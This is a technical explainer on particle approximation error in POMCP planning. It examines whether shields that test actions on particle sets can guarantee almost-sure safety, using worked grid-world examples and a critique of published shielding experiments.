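# Particle approximation error in POMCP, and whether enough particles can guarantee safety

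## POMCP, beliefs and two meanings of safety

Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP) is an algorithm for choosing actions when an agent cannot see the true state of its surroundings. It keeps a finite set of guesses about that state, simulates possible futures from randomly drawn guesses, and picks the action whose simulations did best on average. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced the algorithm. POMCP suits problems such as robot navigation, where sensors are noisy and there are very many possible situations.

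Suppose a robot is crossing a cluttered floor. Its planner holds 10,000 guesses about the robot's position, and the next move is harmless from every one of them. But the robot is actually in a cell that matches none of the guesses, and from there the same move ends in a collision. The sensor readings made that cell unlikely but still possible. A safety check that only tests the move from each guess would let it through. Whether 100,000 guesses or a million would make such a check trustworthy depends on how the planner generates them and on what "safe" has to mean.

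### States, histories and beliefs

POMCP plans in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions and a set of observations. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P^a_{ss'}$. The agent then receives a numerical reward and an observation $o$, which has probability $Z^a_{s'o}$ given $a$ and $s'$, but it never sees $s'$ itself. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The discounted sum of rewards is called the return, and the agent aims to maximise its expected value.

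All that the agent has to go on is its history $h$, the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. From the history follows the belief, the probability of each state given everything that has happened:

$$B(s,h) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t = h)$$

After a new action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' theorem turns the old belief into the new one:

$$B(s', hao) = \frac{\sum_{s} Z^a_{s'o}\, P^a_{ss'}\, B(s,h)}{\sum_{s}\sum_{s''} Z^a_{s''o}\, P^a_{ss''}\, B(s,h)}$$

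The numerator is the probability of arriving in $s'$ and then observing $o$ there. The denominator adds up this probability over all arrival states, so the new probabilities sum to one.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) uses a grid world with a slippery floor, where each move takes the robot to the neighbouring cell with probability 0.8 and one cell too far with probability 0.2. The robot starts in the top left corner, cell $g_{11}$, and moves east, so it is now in $g_{12}$ (probability 0.8) or $g_{13}$ (probability 0.2). Assume a sensor reports which of these two cells the robot is in and is right 90% of the time, and suppose it reports $g_{12}$. Multiplying each cell's probability by the probability of this report gives $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ for $g_{12}$ and $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ for $g_{13}$. Dividing by their sum gives a belief of about 97.3%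 for $g_{12}$ and 2.7% for $g_{13}$. A second move east hits the obstacle in $g_{15}$ only if the robot is in $g_{13}$ and overshoots, which has a probability of $0.027 \times 0.2$, or about 0.54%.

For some safety questions the percentages do not matter, only which states are possible at all. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero:

$$\mathrm{supp}(B(\cdot,h)) = \{\, s \in S : B(s,h) > 0 \,\}$$

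The support has its own update. A state $s'$ belongs to the new support if some state in the old support can lead to it under $a$, and if $s'$ can produce the observation $o$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) points out that this calculation needs only the graph of the model, meaning which transitions exist, not their probabilities. In the grid, the support after the first move is $\{g_{12}, g_{13}\}$, and it would be the same if the chance of being in $g_{13}$ were one in a billion.

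### How POMCP chooses an action

POMCP builds a search tree whose nodes stand for histories. The node for history $h$ stores a visit count $N(h)$, a value $V(h)$, which is the mean return of the simulations that passed through it, and a set of sampled states. Each sampled state is a particle. The root is the node for the real history so far. Before every real action the algorithm repeats this loop until its time or its budget of simulations runs out:

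1. Draw a state $s$ at random from the particles at the root.
2. Descend the tree. At each node, once every action there has a child node, take the action $a$ that maximises $V(ha) + c\sqrt{\log N(h) / N(ha)}$. This is the upper-confidence rule. The square root is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.
3. Hand the state and the action to a simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The observation determines which child node comes next. Add the simulated state to the particles of the node it belongs to.
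4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it and play the simulation out with a simple rollout policy, such as random actions.
5. Back up the result. For every action on the path, let $R$ be the discounted return collected from that point onwards, raise $N(ha)$ by one and move the average: $V(ha) \leftarrow V(ha) + (R - V(ha))/N(ha)$.

When the loop ends, the agent executes the action with the highest value, without the bonus, and receives a real observation. The child node that matches this action and observation becomes the new root. POMCP discards the rest of the tree because every other history is now impossible.

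A few settings matter when judging a safety claim. Silver and Veness ended each simulation once discounting reduced further rewards to less than 1% of their undiscounted value, which takes about 90 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.95. Harm after the cut-off doesn't affect the chosen action. They set $c$ to the difference between the highest return in trial runs and the lowest in rollouts, so that the bonus had the same scale as the returns. Sheng and colleagues ran POMCP with 40,000 simulations per real step, a depth of 200, and 10,000 initial particles.

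### Two ways to update the particles

With $K$ particles $B^1, \dots, B^K$, the approximate belief in a state is the share of particles that sit in it:

$$\hat{B}(s,h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} [\,B^i = s\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 if particle $i$ is state $s$ and 0 otherwise. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017) describe this as a count in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, where a state that occurs $n$ times has probability $n/K$. Therefore, 10,000 particles cannot represent any probability between 0 and 0.0001. A state with no particles gets probability zero, the same as an impossible state.

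Silver and Veness describe two procedures for updating the particle set after a real step. One is rejection sampling, which picks a particle at random, passes it through the simulator with the action the agent took, and compares the simulated observation with the real one. If they match, the procedure keeps the simulated next state as a new particle; otherwise it discards that state. It repeats this until it has $K$ new particles. If a share $q$ of the simulations reproduce the real observation, filling the set takes about $K/q$ simulator calls, which is a million calls for 10,000 particles and a one-in-a-hundred observation. If no particle can reproduce the observation, the loop never ends.

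The other procedure, which the full POMCP algorithm uses, takes almost no extra computation. The search has already stored simulated states in the nodes it visited, and the states in the node that becomes the new root serve as the new belief. The number of particles is not fixed in advance. Suppose 30,000 of 40,000 simulations tried the action that the agent ends up taking, and the real observation has a probability of 1% after that action. The new root then holds roughly 300 particles. Silver and Veness illustrate their algorithm with a 50-state environment in which the new root holds three particles, states 27, 36 and 44.

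Not all software called POMCP reuses particles from the search. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), a study of planning with missing data, ran its baseline on the Julia package BasicPOMCP.jl. The paper notes that this package does not reuse search particles and relies on a separate belief updater. A safety argument that quotes a particle count should therefore state which update produced the particles and whether the count refers to the start of the run or to every step.

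### Why a simulator is enough

POMCP draws samples and checks whether two observations are equal. It never evaluates a transition or observation probability in the search or in either update, so it can run with a black-box simulator. Many engineering projects have a simulator long before anyone has written down a probability table.

That property also lets POMCP handle very large problems. An exact Bayes update has to sum over the states. Battleship on a ten-by-ten board, one of the test problems in the 2010 paper, has about $10^{18}$ states, and a partially observable version of Pac-Man has about $10^{56}$. Planners that work with full probabilities must also deal with exponentially more possible histories as the plan gets longer. POMCP samples start states and histories instead of listing them. On a benchmark about a Mars rover that collects rocks, in a version with 247,808 states, Silver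 and Veness report that POMCP with four seconds of online computation matched the solver SARSOP with about 1,000 seconds of preparation. On a version with more than seven million states, they could not run SARSOP or the other planners that need explicit probabilities, but POMCP still produced a usable policy. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) still describes the algorithm as widely adopted, for the same reasons.

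A black-box simulator is convenient, but it makes safety harder to check. The user learns that a state is possible only when the simulator produces it. Without the model's graph, the user cannot compute the belief support, and so cannot check whether the particles cover it.

### Zero harm, or harm below a stated number

People who ask for a safe planner may mean either of two formal requirements.

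The stricter one is the almost-sure reach-avoid specification. It names a set of goal states, REACH, and a set of unsafe states, AVOID. In the definition that Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, give, a policy $\pi$ meets the specification from belief $b$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^{\pi}(\mathrm{AVOID}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_b^{\pi}(\mathrm{REACH}) = 1$$

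The agent must enter unsafe states with probability zero and reach a goal with probability one, with no deadline. Junges and colleagues rely on the fact that only the belief's support matters for this specification. If one belief allows a policy that meets it, so does every other belief with the same support.

A chance constraint tolerates some harm. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define a failure set $\mathcal{F}$ of state-action pairs and ask for the policy with the highest return among those whose probability of ever failing stays within a threshold $\Delta$:

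$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big[\,(s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal{F}\ \text{for some } t \mid b_0\,\big] \le \Delta$$

The execution risk on the left-hand side covers the whole run, not a single step. Moss and colleagues note that industries such as aviation often state their requirements as a target failure probability, so it is natural to ask a customer for a value of $\Delta$.

In the grid example, the second move east has a 0.54% risk of collision. This violates an almost-sure specification, but a chance constraint with $\Delta = 1\%$ allows the move as long as the rest of the run adds less than about half a percentage point of risk.

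Whether enough particles can guarantee safety depends on which meaning of safety is used. With an almost-sure specification, one missing state can void the guarantee, however improbable that state is, so adding particles helps only if the set comes to contain every state that matters. With a chance constraint, the total probability of the missing states matters, and adding particles can bring it below a stated bound, at least with a stated confidence.

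A belief support is winning if some policy meets the almost-sure specification from it, and a winning region is a set of winning supports. Any subset of a winning support is also winning, because fewer possible states leave fewer ways to violate the specification.

A shield removes every action that could lead out of the winning region and leaves the planner free to choose among the rest. In the grid, when both $g_{12}$ and $g_{13}$ are possible, the shield of Sheng and colleagues removes the move east because one of the resulting states is the obstacle in $g_{15}$. If $g_{13}$ is missing from the particles, no simulated successor lands in $g_{15}$, so there is no longer a reason to remove the move. Because subsets of winning supports are also winning, omitting a possible state can only make a situation look safer than it is.

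### Three causes of an unsafe action

A POMCP agent may cause harm because it has too few particles, because its reward function penalizes the harm too little, or because its search was too short to find the harm. Adding particles fixes only the first problem, and the accident looks the same whichever problem caused it.

In the benchmarks, other rewards can often outweigh the penalty for harm. In Silver and Veness's Pac-Man, the agent earns 10 for a food pellet and loses 100 for dying. With their discount of 0.95 per step, a certain death 20 steps away has a present penalty of only about 36, less than the reward for eating four pellets now, ignoring the pellets the agent loses by dying. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, study a mobile robot that earns more on each stretch of its path by moving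 faster, which also raises its risk of collision.

In Sheng and colleagues' grid world, the penalty is 5 for a collision and 1 for each step, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1,000, so a detour of six extra steps is worse than hitting an obstacle. Without a shield, POMCP entered unsafe states once per run on average in the smallest grid. That model has 37 states and the planner began with 10,000 particles, so a shortage of particles is an unlikely explanation. In their largest refuelling task, the average was 192.1 unsafe states per run, with a return of −199. Both figures are consistent with a robot that runs out of energy early and then sits still, losing 1 per step, since the reward contains no separate penalty for an empty battery. Under these rewards, even a planner with a perfect belief and unlimited time could accept such outcomes.

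Moss and colleagues separate the failure probability from the reward so that the designer can state a target level of safety instead of tuning a penalty until the behaviour looks right. Carr and colleagues likewise warn that an agent may trade safety for performance when safety is coded as reward.

Short searches can also fail because, even when the particles include the dangerous state, the simulations may never play out the sequence of events that leads from it to harm. *POrTAL* (2025), a paper on a related planner for robots, observes that few rollouts receive any reward when horizons are long, which increases the number of simulations POMCP needs. Simulations likewise seldom reach a rare penalty deep in the tree. Poor parameter settings can also cause errors. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, deliberately gave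 one POMCP parameter a wrong value. The planner's average performance hardly changed, but it occasionally took wrong actions, so a good average score is weak evidence that a planner is safe.

The remaining cause is a particle set that misrepresents the belief. The set may have the wrong proportions, which distorts the action values and any estimate of the failure probability. It may also omit a possible state, which can reverse a shield's decision to allow or block an action. In the grid example, 10,000 independent draws from the exact belief would put about 270 particles in $g_{13}$, while a set of 20 would miss that cell 58% of the time. Over successive updates, a set can also lose all its particles near the true state, which is called particle deprivation. Silver and Veness prove that the search converges to the optimal values if the belief is correct, but a finite particle set does not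 in general meet that condition.

Search error and particle error are easy to confuse in practice, because both depend on the number of simulations in the version of POMCP that reuses its tree. A designer who cuts the time per step gets a shallower search and, one step later, fewer particles. Mazzi and colleagues remark that POMCP sometimes misjudges the risk of an action when time limits or weak hardware restrict the number of particles, and either error could cause such a misjudgment.

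*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) bounds an agent's regret, its shortfall against the best possible policy, with separate terms for particle approximation error and Monte-Carlo planning error. On a model small enough for exact Bayes updates, an engineer can separate the two experimentally by giving the planner the exact belief, leaving the reward and search unchanged, and checking whether the unsafe action persists. *Missingness-MDPs* reports a partial version of this substitution, in which POMCP received the true belief whenever its own collapsed after an observation that its particles had not predicted. POMCP needed this substitution to compete with the policies of SARSOP, which works from an explicit model. Longer searches would not have supplied the true belief, because every simulation starts from a state already in the particle set.

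## The claim that enough particles make a shielded planner safe

The shield of Sheng and colleagues tests each action on the particles, because they are POMCP's only record of where the robot might be. The paper's two public versions differ on whether testing the particles is enough to guarantee an almost-sure specification. The first version dates from September 2023. Sheng and colleagues then presented the work at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2024, with an implementation that extends PRISM, a tool for checking probabilistic models.

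### How the shield tests an action

Before the robot moves, a solver computes a winning region from the graph of the model, using a method from Junges and colleagues. It looks for simple policies that each win from some set of states, adds those sets to the region, and searches again with the known policies available as shortcuts, until it finds nothing new. During planning, the shield looks up every belief support that an action could lead to, one for each possible observation.

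Sheng and colleagues apply this test in two ways. In prior pruning, the planner tests every action before the search begins. It passes the root particles through the simulator, groups the resulting states by simulated observation, and checks whether each group is in the winning region. If any group is outside it, the planner removes the action from the root of the tree.

When the particles in the grid are in $g_{12}$ and $g_{13}$, a move east can end in $g_{13}$ or $g_{14}$. It can also overshoot from $g_{13}$ into the obstacle at $g_{15}$, so prior pruning removes that move.

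Prior pruning protects only the next real move. Simulations can still run through obstacles several steps later, which distorts the values of the actions at the root. On-the-fly backtracking applies the test during the search. Whenever a simulation takes action $a$ at history $h$ and arrives in state $s'$ with observation $o$, the planner adds $s'$ to the particles at node $hao$ and looks up whether the enlarged set is winning. If it isn't, the planner cuts off the branch $ha$. In the grid, this happens once a simulation draws $g_{13}$, tries the move east and overshoots into $g_{15}$.

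Prior pruning can miss a danger even when the particles include the dangerous state, because each call to the simulator returns only one of the possible successors. Sheng and colleagues do not specify how many calls each particle gets. With one call each, a set that has a single particle in $g_{13}$ produces a simulated collision only 20% of the time, so the move east passes the test in the other 80% of cases. With $n$ particles in that cell, the chance of missing the collision is $0.8^n$, which is 11% for ten particles and about 1% for twenty.

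### From a guarantee to a condition

In the first version, Sheng and colleagues argue that the action chosen after prior pruning is "guaranteed to yield winning beliefs", and that the resulting policy completely avoids unsafe states. The argument is sound if the shield tests the true belief support and the simulator produces every successor. They treat the particle set as if it were the true belief support.

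The second version of the paper concedes that approximate beliefs may leave out unsafe states. It adds that a "sufficiently large particle set" can offer safety guarantees, but it gives neither a particle count nor a proof.

In the grid, 10,000 independent draws from the exact belief would almost never miss $g_{13}$. But any finite number of random draws has a nonzero chance of missing a possible state. A large particle set can therefore support at best a chance constraint, and Sheng and colleagues give no threshold $\Delta$ for it. The abstract in the paper's publication record still describes the experiments as showing that the shields "successfully guarantee safety".

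To be usable, the condition would have to specify at least the probability of the least likely state that the particle set must include, the number of steps over which the set must keep including it, and the confidence required. Without these, a designer cannot tell whether 10,000 particles are enough for a new model. The result for the grid doesn't transfer to a model in which the dangerous state has a probability of one in a million.

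### Why missing particles only produce false safe verdicts

The proof that subsets of winning supports are also winning is short. Suppose a policy $\pi$ wins from a belief $b$ with support $\Theta$. Its probability of entering an unsafe state is an average over the possible starting states:

$$\Pr\nolimits_b^{\pi}(\mathrm{AVOID}) = \sum_{s \in \Theta} b(s)\, \Pr\nolimits_s^{\pi}(\mathrm{AVOID}) = 0$$

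Here $\Pr_s^{\pi}$ is the probability when the run starts in state $s$. Every weight $b(s)$ is above zero and no probability is negative, so the sum can be zero only if $\Pr_s^{\pi}(\mathrm{AVOID}) = 0$ for each $s$ in $\Theta$. Similarly, the average probability of reaching the goal can be 1 only if the probability is 1 from each state. The policy therefore also wins from any belief over a non-empty subset of $\Theta$. Junges and colleagues derive the same result from the graph, using the fact that whatever an action can lead to from the subset, it can also lead to from the full set.

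If every particle is in a possible state, each group of simulated successors is a subset of the true support for that observation. When all the true supports are winning, all the groups are winning too, so missing particles never cause the shield to block an action. But a true support can be losing while the subset that the particles represent is winning. The shield then gives a false safe verdict, approving an action that it would forbid given the full belief support.

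When a shield's log shows a blocked action, the particles contained an actual reason to block it, but an approval only means that the current sample contained no such reason. Adding particles to an existing set can turn an approval into a block but never the reverse, so any error caused by having too few particles is the approval of an action that should have been blocked.

The argument assumes that every particle is a possible state. This can fail if the simulator is wrong or if the planner adds altered copies of existing particles to restore variety. With impossible states among the particles, the check can raise false alarms as well as miss dangers. The argument also assumes that the lookup accepts subsets of the supports in the region. The implementation of Junges and colleagues does this by storing only the largest winning supports it has found.

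A state missing from the particle set can matter even if the robot would be safe when that state is the only possibility. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* contains a small model in which the agent has to take action $c$ in state $s_0$, but the same action leads to a sink in state $s_3$. The agent can complete its task with certainty if it always observes its state, but not if it might be in either of these two. A particle set that includes only one of them doesn't reveal the conflict, so checking the particles for unsafe cells isn't enough to show whether the missing states were harmless.

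### On-the-fly backtracking has the same weakness

In the first version, the argument for on-the-fly backtracking is that the search has already simulated the chosen action and the shield has allowed it, so the policy is safe and satisfies the almost-sure specification. The second version drops the words about the specification but keeps the conclusion that the policy is safe, with no condition on the particles. The argument for factored shields, which use a separate winning region for each part of the model, also has no condition on the particles.

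The objection to prior pruning also applies here, since more simulations from the same root particles cannot reveal a collision that starts from a cell those particles don't include. The particle sets deeper in the tree are built from these root particles, so they have the same gap.

On-the-fly backtracking does close the other gap in prior pruning, which comes from sampling successors. A particle in $g_{13}$ may start hundreds of simulations in one search, and each simulation of the move east is another chance to sample the overshoot. The more often the search tries that action, the more reliable this is. With the belief from the earlier example, a simulation of the move east has a 0.54% chance of ending in $g_{15}$. The chance that no simulation has hit the obstacle is therefore 58% after 100 simulations of the move and 0.4% after 1,000.

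The test is also weakest at the nodes the search has visited least. A new node starts with a single particle, and a set of one state is the easiest to approve because every subset of a winning set is winning. More simulations make the test stricter, but the upper-confidence rule sends most of them to actions that already have high estimated values. This is less of a problem at the root, where the action with the highest value has usually had many simulations. Deeper in the tree, the test may fail to exclude unsafe futures at nodes with few particles, and these futures then count towards the value of the action at the root.

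One false safe verdict can also undermine the rest of the run. The shield guarantees that from every support in the winning region, some action keeps the robot inside that region. If the true support has left the largest possible winning region, no policy can still meet the almost-sure specification. The robot may be unharmed, and the shield may keep approving actions because the particles still look winning. If a later observation brings the missing states back into the particle set, the shield may have to block every action.

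### The experiment

Sheng and colleagues tested the shields on three kinds of task. Obstacle is the slippery grid at different sizes. In Refuel, the robot also has a limited battery and uncertain readings of its position and charge. In Rocksample, it must not collect dangerous rocks and can find out a rock's quality only from an adjacent cell. The paper's first version gives 10,000 particles in each belief state, while the second gives 10,000 initial particles, so far fewer may remain after the first step.

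The table lists results averaged over 10 runs. Unsafe visits are the number per run without a shield, and the two rightmost columns give the returns with factored shields.

| Task | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, prior pruning | Return, on-the-fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1.0 | 978.9 | 921.7 | 968.7 |
| Obstacle, 8×8 | 65 | 2.0 | 972.0 | 962.9 | 979.8 |
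| Obstacle, 9×9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuel, 6×6, battery 8 | 272 | 20.4 | 861.4 | 912.8 | 917.8 |
| Refuel, 9×9, battery 6 | 470 | 40.0 | 741.9 | −259.6 | 760.8 |
| Refuel, 12×12, battery 8 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rocksample, 6×6, 3 rocks | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 |
| Rocksample, 8×8, 4 rocks | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rocksample, 9×9, 6 rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

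With a shield, the planner made no unsafe visits in any case that finished. The centralized shield, which needs a winning region for the whole model, exceeded its one-hour limit on the largest Refuel task and the two larger Rocksample tasks. The factored shields finished on all nine tasks.

This is good evidence that a shield changes the planner's behaviour, but the unshielded planner was a weak baseline because the penalty was only 5 for a collision and 20 for a dangerous rock. The paper's example of an unsafe path runs straight through $g_{15}$ and reaches the goal in six steps. Its return is $1{,}000 - 6 - 5 = 989$, if later rewards count in full. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shield from the effect of a low penalty, and a baseline with a much higher penalty would have been more informative.

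The tasks are also easy to cover with particles. In seven of the nine, 10,000 particles outnumber the states. Even the largest task has about 33,000 observations for its 1.2 million states, so if each state produced a single observation, an average observation would leave only about 36 candidate states. Overshooting is common in the Obstacle grid, where it happens in one move out of five. A planner that passes these tests may still fail in a model where the dangerous state is very unlikely.

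Zero unsafe visits also satisfy only half of the specification, because the robot must reach the goal as well. In the two larger Refuel tasks, prior pruning with factored shields gave average returns of about −250. Since the goal reward is 1,000, these averages suggest that most runs ended before the robot reached the goal. The theorem of Junges and colleagues guarantees reaching the goal only for a shielded agent that is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any belief support that recurs forever. POMCP executes the action with the highest estimated value, so it need not be fair. The guarantee that the agent avoids unsafe states doesn't require fairness.

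### How much ten clean runs can show

If a planner fails in a share $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with $n$ clean runs at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 10$ this one-sided bound is about 26%. A shielded planner that has an accident in 25% of its runs could therefore have produced any of the clean results in the experiment. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for sensor error rates. The upper limit of that interval for zero events in ten trials is about 31%.

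In the experiment, 30 combinations of task and shield finished, giving 300 clean runs. Together, these runs put the average failure rate across the combinations below about 1%. But they are weak evidence about any particular combination, such as the largest Rocksample task with on-the-fly backtracking, which has only ten runs.

For some tasks, even the difference between the shielded and unshielded planners is uncertain. In Rocksample with four rocks, the unshielded planner averaged 0.5 unsafe visits per run, or five visits in ten runs. At least five of those runs had no unsafe visits, and if all five visits happened in one run, the other nine had none. A planner with a 10% chance of failing in each run has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

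A designer can use the same formula to calculate how many runs are needed to test for a target failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a planner fails in fewer than 1% of runs requires 299 runs without a failure, and a target of 0.1% requires 2,995. The result applies only to the tested model and settings, including the number of particles.

Counting accidents can also miss many of the shield's errors. In the grid, a false approval of the move east leads to a collision only 0.54% of the time, or about once in 185 false approvals on average. Ten runs without an accident could therefore include many false approvals. Comparing each approval with the verdict on the exact belief support would reveal these errors even when no accident follows.

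### Later work has not tested the particle count

A brief search found no study that varies the number of particles in a shielded POMCP planner and counts unsafe visits. The shielding paper's publication record lists no code, so repeating the experiment with different settings would mean rebuilding the planner.

The closest successor, from an overlapping team, is *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which considers a robot that moves among pedestrians. The planner predicts where the pedestrians will go and draws a region around each prediction, with a size that depends on recent prediction errors. The shield then tries to keep the robot out of these regions with certainty for the next three steps. According to the theorem, the robot keeps its distance from pedestrians at least a share $1-\delta$ of the time on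 average. After the theorem, Sheng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that approximate beliefs may compromise safety. Their result assumes a "sufficiently large particle set" and a substantial number of simulations, which they say together give near-perfect belief estimates.

Stating the assumption next to the theorem is an improvement, but the paper again gives no number. Even a near-perfect estimate may not be enough, because the shield's test depends on which states the estimated belief includes, and a belief accurate to within a hundredth of a percent can still omit a possible state.

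Sheng, Yu and colleagues ran all their experiments with 10,000 initial particles and 4,096 simulations per step, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For $\delta = 5\%$, the shielded robot kept its distance between 95.1% and 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield. But the robot's sensor narrows its position down to a block of two by two cells, so 10,000 particles were ample and the experiments could hardly have revealed the effects of having too few.

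Scarbro and Mangal come closest to testing what a sample leaves out, although they sample whole beliefs instead of states. They assume the designer knows each sensor error rate only as an interval, so many different beliefs fit the same history. One of their shields tests actions on 500 sampled beliefs. Another uses an outer envelope, a set that contains every belief compatible with the history and the intervals. The envelope shield has a proof of soundness that the sampled version lacks.

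Each shield ran 200 times per condition. On a task about an aircraft that steers along a runway, the sampled shield failed in 26.5% of runs and the envelope in 25.5% when the error rates were drawn at random from the intervals. When an optimizer chose the error rates to cause as many failures as possible, the figures were 34.5% and 27.0%. This is weak evidence that a sample omits the worst cases, because the difference of 7.5 percentage points is only about 1.6 standard errors and each shield ran at the threshold preferred for it. The sampled shield could run on all four tasks, while the envelope was too slow for two. The only reported budget was 500 beliefs, so the results don't show how the failure rate falls as the sample grows.

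Other authors avoid the question by giving the shield a belief support that doesn't come from the particles. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* stores the exact belief support at each node of a POMCP tree, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) updates the support from the graph of the model.

The missing experiment would take little compute on the smaller tasks of Sheng and colleagues. Their shield already requires the graph of the model, so a test program could track the exact support alongside the particles without passing it to the planner. It could then run the planner with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 particles, keep the number of simulations fixed, and record every action that the shield allows based on the particles but would forbid based on the exact support. The test would also have to lower the overshoot probability from 0.2 to,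 say, 0.001 to be informative about rare states. The planner would need a separate belief update for this test, so that the number of particles doesn't depend on the search.

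## How a particle set loses an unsafe state

POMCP draws random samples at several points in each planning step, and an unsafe state can drop out at any of them. A larger initial particle set prevents only some of these losses, so an engineer needs to know where a state dropped out before adding more particles.

### The initial draw

At the start of a run, Silver and Veness draw $K$ particles from the initial state distribution. A state with an initial probability of one in 10,000 is missing from 10,000 draws about 37% of the time. During the first search, however, their pseudocode draws a new start state for every simulation, so the rare state has 40,000 chances to appear in 40,000 simulations. Sheng and colleagues instead describe a fixed initial set of 10,000 particles, so extra simulations cannot add a missing start state.

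The planner's logs don't show this loss at first. The set is still full size, the search runs normally, and the shield approves actions. The first sign may be a real observation that the particles rarely or never predicted, and the robot has already moved by then.

An engineer who can list the possible start states can put at least one particle in each. That is enough for a shield, because its test does not depend on the proportion of particles in each state, but it distorts probabilities. In an unweighted set of 10,000 particles, each particle represents a probability of 0.0001, so giving one to a state with a one-in-a-million chance overstates its probability a hundredfold. The method is also impractical when the list is long, as in Battleship, which has about $10^{18}$ states.

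### One successor for each particle

A dangerous outcome can be missing even when the particle set is perfect. Take ten particles in the slippery grid, eight in $g_{12}$ and two in $g_{13}$. These shares match the exact belief after the robot's first move east, before any sensor reading. Prior pruning now tests a second move east by passing each particle through the simulator, here once each. One possible result is:

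| Particles before the move | Possible landing cells | Landing cells in this draw |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in $g_{12}$ | $g_{13}$ (0.8), $g_{14}$ (0.2) | 6 in $g_{13}$, 2 in $g_{14}$ |
| 2 in $g_{13}$ | $g_{14}$ (0.8), $g_{15}$ (0.2) | 2 in $g_{14}$, none in $g_{15}$ |

The simulated successors are in $g_{13}$ and $g_{14}$, and the obstacle in $g_{15}$ never appears. We assume that the sensor cannot distinguish the landing cells, so they form one group, as in the example of Sheng and colleagues, and that $\{g_{13}, g_{14}\}$ is a winning support. The paper doesn't say whether it is, but this is plausible because a move west from either cell avoids all four obstacles. Under these assumptions, the shield approves the move east. The true support after the move is $\{g_{13}, g_{14}, g_{15}\}$, and the robot hits the obstacle with probability $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%.

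With a set this small, the test gives a false safe verdict 64% of the time, because the probability that both particles in $g_{13}$ land in $g_{14}$ is $0.8 \times 0.8$.

An engineer can check for this loss by repeating the test on the same particles with new random numbers and seeing whether the verdict changes. In the example, 36% of repetitions block the move, so ten repetitions would all approve it only about 1% of the time. Agreement between repetitions is weaker evidence, because if the robot overshot once in a thousand moves instead of once in five, all ten would almost always wrongly approve the move.

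If the planner has the model's graph, it can eliminate this loss by listing every successor of each distinct particle state. The successors of $g_{12}$ are $g_{13}$ and $g_{14}$, and those of $g_{13}$ are $g_{14}$ and $g_{15}$, so the shield blocks the move every time. In this case two lookups replace ten simulator calls. A simulator call also returns only one of the possible observations, so the planner should place each listed successor in the group of every observation that successor can produce. But the planner still lists successors only for states that have particles, so it misses the collision if $g_{13}$ has none.

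A designer who has only a black-box simulator can use the search for a second test. The search will usually sample the overshoot, but without on-the-fly backtracking, such collisions only lower the action's value. Before the robot acts, the planner could repeat the shield's test on the states the search has stored under the chosen action, which takes little extra computation because those states are already in memory.

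### Dividing the simulations among actions and observations

When POMCP reuses its previous search, it keeps only the simulated states that match the real action and observation. If 25,000 of 40,000 simulations tried the chosen action and the observation had a probability of 0.001, the new root holds about 25 particles, whether the run began with 10,000 particles or ten million. A state with 1% probability under the new belief is missing from a set of 25 particles about 78% of the time.

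*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) describes the same dependence on how often the search has simulated a history. It adds that the number of particles may shrink over time as the set loses variety.

The particle count can also recover without the particles regaining their variety. The next search starts its 40,000 simulations from the same 25 particles, or about 1,600 from each. If the next real observation is common, the new root may hold 10,000 particles again, all descended from at most 25 states. A log of particle counts would show a brief dip followed by a full recovery. A better log also records the number of distinct states and of distinct ancestors from a few steps earlier.

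Unusual actions make the problem worse because the search has rarely simulated them. If a human operator or a backup controller overrides the planner, the search may have simulated the chosen action only 100 times, and an observation with a probability of 0.01 would then leave about one particle. People are most likely to override a planner when something has already gone wrong, and losing the belief at that point could make the situation worse.

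*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* separates the belief inside the search tree from the belief that tracks the real state, so the tracked belief no longer depends on which actions the search tried most often. Rejection sampling can track the real state, but collecting 10,000 particles after an observation with a probability of 0.001 takes about ten million simulator calls. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) calls the update intractable for camera images, even with a perfect simulator, because a simulated image so rarely matches the real one.

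### Lost states have no descendants

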